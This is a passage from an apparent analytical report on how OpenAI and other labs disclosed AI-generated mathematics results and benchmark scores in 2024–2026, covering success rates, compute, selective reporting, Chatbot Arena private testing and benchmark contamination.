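The ban on partial results also means that a lab using this prompt could not present a weaker theorem as its original aim without contradicting the prompt. But OpenAI published the prompt after the model had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered plan. Earlier prompts could have failed, or this one could have failed in many other runs. Bloom said that AI companies were attacking many open problems at once "and only reporting the successes, of course".

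He liked the proof, which he called short and elementary, but traced its main ideas at least as far back as a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger. That paper is not among the proof's ten references. OpenAI had therefore heard a public complaint about missing citations three weeks before it announced the Astra results.

A published prompt lets outsiders judge how much help the model received and measure how often it succeeds. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public at the same time as the proof, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Anyone with access to the model could run the prompt ten times, without giving the model access to the published proof, and count the successes. Boldt compares this to chemistry, where researchers describe their experiments in detail even though chance always affects the outcome. Nobody could run this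 test on Astra in August, because OpenAI had released neither the model nor the prompts.

| | Unit distance (May) | Cycle double cover (July) | Ten results (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unnamed internal model | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Internal version of Astra |
| Prompt | Not published | Published in full | Not published |
| Lean formalisation | A month later | With the proof | With the proofs |
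| Success rate per run | About half, at the largest budget | Not stated | Not stated |
| Token cost | Not stated | Not stated | About $2,000 in total |
| Number of problems tried | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the three announcements includes the number of problems tried, although OpenAI gave an approximate figure for the 372 results it released in October.

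## OpenAI's October 2026 release of 372 results

On 28 August 2026, four weeks after announcing the ten Astra results, OpenAI began training another internal model. By 6 October it had published more than 700 papers containing that model's mathematics and disclosed roughly how many problems the model had tried, which it had not done in May, July or August. In September, however, it twice announced results before outsiders could examine them.

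### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, a question that had gone unanswered for about 90 years. OpenAI's model proved that such a flow can. Company executives told reporters about the proof on 8 September before releasing it, which Stan (2026) complained about in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. OpenAI posted the paper and a Lean formalisation the same day, so the delay apparently lasted only hours.

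*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, in which the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. This prompted them to set the new model to work on every open Millennium problem and "a few other high-impact problems". The agents had a proof by 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

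OpenAI disclosed more about compute than it had in August. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems they attempted. Five Millennium problems were still unsolved a month later, so much of the other 170 billion tokens must have gone to failed attempts. An estimate of the compute needed to solve one Millennium problem should therefore start from 300 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives spoke of a cost of "millions of dollars" and that roughly 10,000 agents were at work. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about 100 years.

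The rumour itself helped in a way. In July OpenAI had told a model to assume that a proof existed, and in September its researchers had reason to think that somebody had one. Such a rumour supplies no step of the proof, but it makes a lab much more willing to spend millions of dollars on a problem.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, suspected OpenAI might have had more help than that. He and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked in the same area for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. By his account, OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after hearing about their work. He asked whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, OpenAI did not answer.

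Buckmaster is a party to a dispute over credit, and an unanswered question is not evidence that OpenAI used the drafts. But outsiders cannot tell from the proof whether it did. If the drafts were in the training data, the model had human help that a Lean check could not detect.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* emphasized the company's decision not to claim the million-dollar prize. That decision is weak evidence against the result, since anyone can check the Lean proof by machine.

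### A hundred results that nobody could see

On 21 September OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved "more than 100" other long-standing open problems, but gave no details of them. In August mathematicians could at least read the proofs, but now they had only a number. Somebody working on an open problem could not tell whether the model had already solved it.

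OpenAI said that the model's pace had surprised its own mathematicians, and that it was discussing how best to inform the field. It had approached several outside mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the unseen results. More than 600 mathematicians answered its survey, and the group published its recommendations on 29 September. OpenAI released the results a week later.

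It was sensible of OpenAI to ask for advice first, and the October release contained more information than the August one. But OpenAI could have asked without announcing the results. People heard about the model's success 15 days before they could check any of the results or learn how many problems the model had failed to solve.

### What came with the papers

On 6 October OpenAI put 722 papers in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted them into 372 families, each about one open problem, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems.

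OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company also published Lean proofs of many of the results, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an estimate of the compute. Leech and colleagues found prompts only for the ten results with reasoning summaries. Those ten are less than 3% of the 372, and OpenAI does not explain in the announcement how it picked them. If it picked the tidiest runs, they are a poor guide to the other 362.

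Almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, wrote "most", which allows for more exceptions. Either way, OpenAI was no longer using thousands of agents on each problem. But the description would still be true if OpenAI had run each problem ten times, with one agent and one prompt each time. If the model had succeeded in only one of the ten runs on each problem it solved, its success rate per attempt would be 0.9%, although it had solved 9.3% of the problems.

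The result that attracted the most attention was an exception to the usual procedure. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros of a function called the zeta function on the centre line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a sliver at the edge, which becomes narrower higher up the strip. The model proved that there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", said Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). (Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis the following month.)

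OpenAI states in its repository notes that this proof did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues inferred that it needed far more compute than the average result. They are probably right, in which case a reader who combined Kontorovich's remark with the published average would badly underestimate how much compute the proof needed.

### Success rates of 9%, 6% and 45%

The 372 results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and said the model had solved special cases of another 27%. A special case is a weaker theorem than the one the problem asks for. Publishing one isn't outcome switching if the lab labels it as a special case, but the success rate depends on whether special cases count as successes.

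| What counts as a success | Successes | Problems tried | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 372 results | 372 | About 4,000 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | About 335 | About 4,000 | 8.4% |
| A full solution only | About 234 | About 4,000 | 5.9% |
| OpenAI's earlier figure | Not stated | Not stated | 45% |

Leech and colleagues took the 45% from a post by the mathematician Elliot Glazer about an earlier OpenAI announcement. They noted that the October rate was lower but did not explain what the earlier figure measured. Without its numerator and denominator, nobody can tell whether the model did worse in October or was just given a different list.

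A longer list of problems could account for the whole drop. Suppose, for illustration, that the 45% was the success rate behind the hundred or so solved problems that OpenAI mentioned on 21 September. The model would then have tried about 220 problems by that date. If all 100 solutions were among the 372, the remaining 3,780 problems would have yielded about 270 results, a rate of 7%. The same model would have scored 45% on the first list and 9.3% on the combined one.

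The choice of rate matters to anyone who wants to use the model. Suppose a mathematics department has ten open problems, each as hard as a typical problem on the list its chosen rate comes from. At a rate of 9.3%, the department has a 38% chance of getting nothing and a 55% chance of getting no full solutions. At 45%, the chance of getting nothing would be under 1%.

Leech and colleagues used a list that OpenAI did not draw up, the 500 most important open problems in mathematics as ranked by AI systems, and counted apparent proofs of 90. That is 18%, about twice the rate on OpenAI's own list, and the true rate could be higher if OpenAI never tried some of the 500. The model may have done better on these problems because OpenAI tried them more often, or because importance is a poor measure of difficulty for an AI. Unlike the published totals, a list of the failed problems with the number of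 attempts at each could show which explanation is right.

Few of the October results can be the kind of lucky counterexample that Gowers had in mind in May. Only 78 of the 372 (21%) are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs.

### Three hours for the average result

OpenAI stated that "the average result" used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. A failed problem has no result, so the average seems to exclude the roughly 3,600 failures, which OpenAI did not address in the announcement.

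At three hours each, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours. The full cost depends on how long the model worked on the problems it did not solve:

| Time spent on each failed problem | Total | Per result | Per full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1,100 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| 3 hours | 12,000 hours | 32 hours | 51 hours |
| 10 hours | 37,000 hours | 101 hours | 160 hours |

The three hours and the ten are both invented figures for the failures. The longer time is plausible because a failed run has no proof to end it early.

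Hours of ChatGPT Pro are also an awkward unit. Customers have some idea of what ChatGPT Pro can do in three hours, but outsiders do not know exactly how much computation that involves. Leech and colleagues estimate between one and 20 million tokens, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per result would be about $1,100 to $11,000. OpenAI's August figure of $2,000 was also ambiguous, but it was in dollars and based on the published prices of a model anyone could buy.

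Even by the highest of these estimates, the average result took 20 million tokens, less than a six-thousandth of the 130 billion that OpenAI reported for the Navier–Stokes proof. This is good evidence that the model can settle many open problems without using an enormous number of tokens, however one treats the failures.

An average doesn't show how much the hours varied between results. If OpenAI took the mean of all 372 results, none of them, including the quasi-Riemann proof, can have used more than about 1,100 hours. If it left out the exceptional results, the average puts no limit on the hours those results used. OpenAI could have resolved this by publishing a table of the hours used for each result.

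### Lean proofs, withdrawals and repairs

Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. In a list of facts about 372 problems, that sounds like 156 problems. But the 42% counts manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge. OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 manuscripts out of 719. (The original total was 722, and the difference matches the three papers it had withdrawn by then.)

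Since a family can contain several manuscripts, the share of families with at least one Lean proof could be quite different from the share of manuscripts with one. If each family had two manuscripts, the 300 formalised manuscripts could belong to as few as 150 families (40%) or as many as 300 (81%). A family's formalised manuscript may also prove only a supporting result, leaving the theorem that answers the original question without a Lean proof.

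When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistake.

Errors soon turned up elsewhere. By 8 October, two days after the release, OpenAI had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three because of a sign error. By 10 October, three had been withdrawn and 14 repaired. Leech and colleagues considered this normal for research mathematics. The 17 papers are only 2.4% of the 722, but that is a minimum, because four days is far too short to find most of the mistakes in so many papers.

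The papers also depend on one another. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A 62-page proof by the model would extend this result to solutions in fractions, but it relies on two other new results in the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If either is wrong, the proof fails too. Four other papers cite the quasi-Riemann proof. Anyone who treats each paper's small chance of error as independent will therefore underestimate how many could be wrong at once.

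### What August had left out

The most valuable addition in October was the number of problems tried, which let readers calculate a success rate, although they could still dispute how to define it. In August, readers knew only that there were ten solutions, so the success rate could have been 50% or 2%.

| | Ten results (August) | 372 results (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | Not stated | About 4,000 |
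| Attempts per problem | Not stated | Not stated in the announcement |
| Compute | About $2,000, either for all ten or, as Willison read it, for each | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result |
| Prompts | None | For ten results |
| Model's account of its reasoning | For all ten results | For ten results |
| Lean proofs | For all ten results | For 300 of 719 manuscripts |

The October release included reasoning and Lean proofs for a much smaller share of its results. Scale partly explains this, since formalising hundreds of new papers is a large job, and OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. Scale seems a weaker reason for not publishing the prompts, which already existed for every run.

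OpenAI also handled corrections better than in August, when Il Foglio had to use the web archive to trace a changed sentence. In October the repository included a public history of withdrawals and repairs, so readers could see which papers had failed. Trial registers similarly keep the earlier versions of each entry.

October's success rate gives little better than a guess at how many problems Astra tried in August. At 9.3%, ten successes would suggest about 107 problems, but the two releases used different models, and OpenAI may have chosen the problems differently.

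### How mathematicians reacted

Those who welcomed the release were mostly impressed by the theorems. Tim Santens, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought the quasi-Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique of his, and two papers that use it, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. Leech and colleagues made more use of the added detail, calling 372 out of 4,000 "insanely impressive", which nobody could have judged from a list of successes alone.

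Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, complained that OpenAI had not shared how it selected them or how often its attempts failed. He was only partly right about the failures, because the company had said how many problems it posed, and about 91% of them produced no published result. That gives a failure rate per problem, but mathematicians still could not calculate one per attempt or see whether the model did worse in some fields than in others. Wilton also expected checking and understanding the proofs to take months.

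The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the release on 7 October in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Terence Tao reposted on his blog. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", the association wrote. It called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power", denied that the release advanced mathematics and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

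More disclosure would not have satisfied the Association, because it objected to the lab doing this work at all. Its doubts about whether the release advances mathematics are less persuasive, because it does not discuss any theorems in its statement. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) imagined G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. Aaronson added that the Association's members speak only for themselves, though he too wanted mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

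The Association also accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central premise. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) does begin by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, but it then explains how labs that continue should publish their results. OpenAI followed some of that advice. It responded to the request to stop by saying that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models to develop better tools for science, and that it was working to release this one.

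Keeping the model closed makes the results harder to judge and also raises a question of fairness. The group theorist Xiaolei Wu had tried many times to get ChatGPT to settle whether Thompson's group F has a property called amenability. The October release included a proof that F is not amenable. Wu guessed that the earlier attempts had lacked either the newest model or enough tokens. Anyone with access to the internal model could find out which by running it with the same token budget Wu had used. A week before the release, Matteo Capucci (2026) had argued that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models.

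By late October, mathematicians were again waiting for OpenAI to release a result it had announced. The company had said it was holding the work back until the Lean formalisation was finished. In a statement that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on 27 October, the advisory group replied that the formalisation was now complete by OpenAI's own account, and that there was "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". The group also objected that OpenAI had asked selected scientists to lead the work of understanding the result, and said everyone should have had the same access.

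## Benchmark scores, compute budgets and private test runs

A benchmark score looks more complete than a list of solved problems because readers know how many problems are on the test. But a lab can still choose how much compute to spend, which harness and model version to use, and how many runs to make before it reports a score. OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 shows how much these choices matter.

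### o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks from ARC Prize, a nonprofit. In the first, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The best general language models' scores rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize then tested o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles, at two levels of compute that OpenAI specified.

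| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle | About $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize later estimated these costs from the price of a related model, o3-pro. OpenAI had not disclosed the cost of the larger run when it announced the result, so Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, could report only that it used about 172 times as much compute as the smaller one. By the later estimates, the extra compute cost about $453,000 and raised the score by 12 percentage points, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved, compared with the $5 or so per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

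OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since the puzzles are meant for training. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so it could not tell how much of the jump from 5% came from it.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, and ARC Prize tested it on the same kind of puzzles. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one in December. It had less compute available, had no direct training on ARC-AGI, could process images, and had further training for use in products. Because the models differed in all these ways, nobody outside OpenAI could say how much each difference lowered the score.

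ARC Prize refused to publish an official score for the high setting because o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right. Answers that came back sooner were more often correct, and the missing puzzles tended to be ones that models with less compute had also failed. A lab could have truthfully advertised 82%, although o3 had solved only about 30 of the 100 puzzles.

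### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI also reported at the December announcement that o3 solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3, which scored about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The company had therefore not hidden the lower figure, but it had promoted the higher one, which probably came from a version with more compute than customers could use. According to Candid.Technology, OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had since made o3 cheaper and more useful in general.

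Epoch AI suggested that the gap in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* might be due to OpenAI using a more powerful harness, more inference compute or different problems. OpenAI had tested o3 on 180 problems, while Epoch AI had used 290. The choice of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 solutions. If all 180 were among Epoch AI's 290, and o3 had failed the other 110, it would still have scored 16% on the full set.

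A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. According to the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, while Epoch AI measured 11%. OpenAI had stated the number of attempts, so repeated tries cannot explain the difference. Differences in the harness or compute could explain it, but Epoch AI said it lacked "full insight into their methods".

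### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI was still preparing those 50 when it published this explanation after the o3 announcement, so they could not have been used to check the 25% score independently.

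Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before presenting FrontierMath in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement in December. Even then, it did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI conceded that it should have told them more systematically, which the contract allowed.

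No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions, and the released model's score of 10% is some evidence that it didn't, since a model that had memorised most of the answers should have scored much higher. But a lab can benefit from a test without training on it. Its engineers can try several harnesses on the real problems and keep the one that works best, or use the scores to decide which version of a model to develop further. OpenAI's competitors could not do this, because Epoch AI may not share the problems without OpenAI's written consent.

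Epoch AI's FrontierMath pages now carry a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Epoch AI also disclosed that xAI had paid it to test the model Grok 4, and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the results whatever they were. Readers can discount a score that a lab has paid for only if they know about the payment.

### The best of several noisy scores

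Even with a fixed model, harness and budget, scores vary between runs. A lab that reports the highest score from several runs will therefore tend to overstate the model's average performance.

Suppose a model's true score is 70%, but each run gives either 68% or 72%, with equal probability. If the lab makes one run, it will report 70% on average. If it makes two runs and reports the better one, it will report 68% only when both runs come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average reported score is then ¾ × 72 + ¼ × 68 = 71%. If it reports the best of five runs, the average is 71.9%, although the model has not changed.

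Real scores usually follow something closer to a bell curve, which has no fixed maximum, so the overstatement keeps growing as the lab adds runs. The table shows the average overstatement when a lab tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes the best score. A standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around the true value.

| Versions tested | Overstatement in standard deviations | If the standard deviation is 5 points | If it is 10 points |
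|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |

Increasing the number of versions tested from one to ten adds more to the overstatement than increasing it from ten to 50. The overstatement is proportional to the noise in the scores, so a lab can reduce it by testing each version on more problems. A lab can also remove it by testing the best-scoring version again and publishing only the new score.

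### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The operators use a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a rating for each model. On the Arena's scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish the score of only one. In a sample of contests collected between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images, for a total of 43. The paper discloses that several of the researchers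 worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on Chatbot Arena.

The Leaderboard Illusion did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so it tested the effect of selection with its own submissions. It submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. It also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

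LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than the expected statistical noise. That is true, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that may discard the lower score rises in the ranking through noise alone. If that margin is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the highest score among 27 identical versions would be about 20 points too high on average.

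LMArena's objection to the researchers' simulation was stronger. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since testing more versions should raise the best score further. The researchers may have revised the simulation after LMArena criticised it and left the old figure in their summary. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That matches the result for a standard deviation of 5 points in the table above, and would raise a model's expected share of wins against an equal rival from 50% to only about 52%.

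*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in defence of the Arena, explains why the estimates differ so much. The simulation gave the versions different true scores, so most of the gain came from finding a better model, which is partly what benchmarks are for. Only the gain from lucky votes is an error, and it fades as the winning version collects new votes after its release.

The distinction is sound, but the number of private tests still matters. A version that wins on the Arena may only be better at pleasing Arena voters, and new votes from similar visitors would not reveal this. The company may also release a different version from the one it tested. Meta denied in 2025 that it had boosted Llama 4's scores in this way, but *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company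 had "fudged" them.

Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time. LMArena agreed only to state that any company may test several versions, and to label some scores "provisional". The label applies if a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, and stays until the released model has 2,000 new votes. This deals reasonably well with lucky votes, but the discarded scores remain secret. Willison regretted this, because the scores would help outsiders judge how good each company is at building useful models.

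### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can mislead even when every run condition is public, because its problems may be flawed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects, and a model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same.

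OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Usually the tests required details that the problem description had not mentioned, such as a particular function name. A model that could not legitimately solve any of the faulty problems would score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

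The other reason was contamination, meaning that a model had seen the test problems or their solutions during training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case the model recalled the name of a required setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem description for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised each model's score.

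OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones, which is possible because some of the tests accepted incomplete fixes.

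### GPT-6 Astra's launch scores

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which the model has to play unfamiliar games without instructions. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, every leading model scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

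The table compares the test conditions OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* with those Epoch AI reported in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) for its own test of the model.

| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-3 | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced by | OpenAI | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Astra's score | 97.6% | 99.9% | 3% |
| Attempts per problem | Not stated | Not stated | One |
| Compute setting | Best score at any effort level | Best score at any effort level | At most $300 and 72 hours per problem |
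| Harness | Not stated | OpenAI's own, with two settings changed | Code published in full |
| Contamination check | Not stated | Not stated | No solutions known in August 2026 |

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's tests supply much of the missing information. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

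| Effort level | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's figure of 99.9% is therefore the best of six scores that average 98.3%. It overstates the average by less than two points, while the choice of harness changes the score by 37 points. The Next Web's article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes too much of this larger difference. OpenAI's harness contained no solutions and only let Astra keep its own reasoning, and Astra's 62.7% was still a record for the standard harness. The run with OpenAI's features also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

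The comparison with other models is less fair. OpenAI's table lists 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the note about the changed harness mentions only Astra. A commenter in *GPT-6 Astra*, a Hacker News thread that kibae started, quoted OpenAI as estimating that Sol would have scored about 30% with the same harness. If the quotation is accurate, readers who compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% credited the model with about 22 points that came from the harness.

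Less is known about the FrontierMath score. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers. Such a score would have been hard to believe before June, when Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI did not mention in the announcement that it had funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to part of it.

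OpenAI disclosed more about some of the other scores. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, it reported 88.0% for a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. It also checked for contamination on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark but 39% on flaws from the previous three months. Memorised attacks may explain part of that drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and OpenAI warned that some might be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions.

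The scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the main competitor in OpenAI's table, also depend on conditions that a reader could easily miss. According to OpenAI's footnotes, Anthropic modified the BenchCAD benchmark in three ways and changed the tasks and grading of OSWorld 2.0. Anthropic described these changes in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. OpenAI used Anthropic's scores from the modified BenchCAD, but for OSWorld it used Claude scores from the official settings. On two other benchmarks, the scores listed for Fable came from Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Both companies disclosed their changes, but anyone who read only the table would think that all the models were given the same tests.

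Independent testers can compare the models under equal conditions. On FrontierMath Erdős, Astra solved two problems and Fable 5.1 solved none. A difference of two could easily be luck, but Astra later solved one of the problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. On a broader index of benchmarks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found the two models tied, with Astra costing about 40% as much per task. Errors in launch tables do not always favour the company that publishes them. OpenAI's own table had put Astra 4.5 points behind Fable on that index, perhaps because it used an earlier version or different settings.

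### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI changed several scores in the announcement after publishing it. Forlini compared archived copies of the page from the afternoon of the launch with the version online the next day.

| Score | First copy | About three hours later | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
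| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Before the launch, OpenAI sent journalists a draft that put Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%. ARC Prize measured the same score at the maximum effort level, so OpenAI probably replaced it with the higher score from a lower effort level. A policy of reporting the best score at any effort level permits this, but it still involves choosing between results that the company has already seen.

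OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few percentage points between runs, and that the changes were corrections meant to give its best estimates. Some changes favoured Anthropic, whose models gained one or two points on a medical benchmark. But Fable's score on FrontierMath fell by the equivalent of four problems and then rose by two, and OpenAI did not explain why.

The hallucination rates are even harder to interpret. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, noted that OpenAI had not said how many questions the test contained. With 100 questions, the difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about two answers, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, it would be 220 answers, which would mean that the test or the model had changed.

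Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores moved in the last hours before a launch, because the model, harness and grading are often still changing then. He wanted companies to report what had changed in the test whenever they revised a score. Epoch AI already does this for FrontierMath. When it found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, it described each fault, named the models that had solved the corrected problems, and gave the benchmark a new version number.

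## Cryptographic findings and tests for dangerous capabilities

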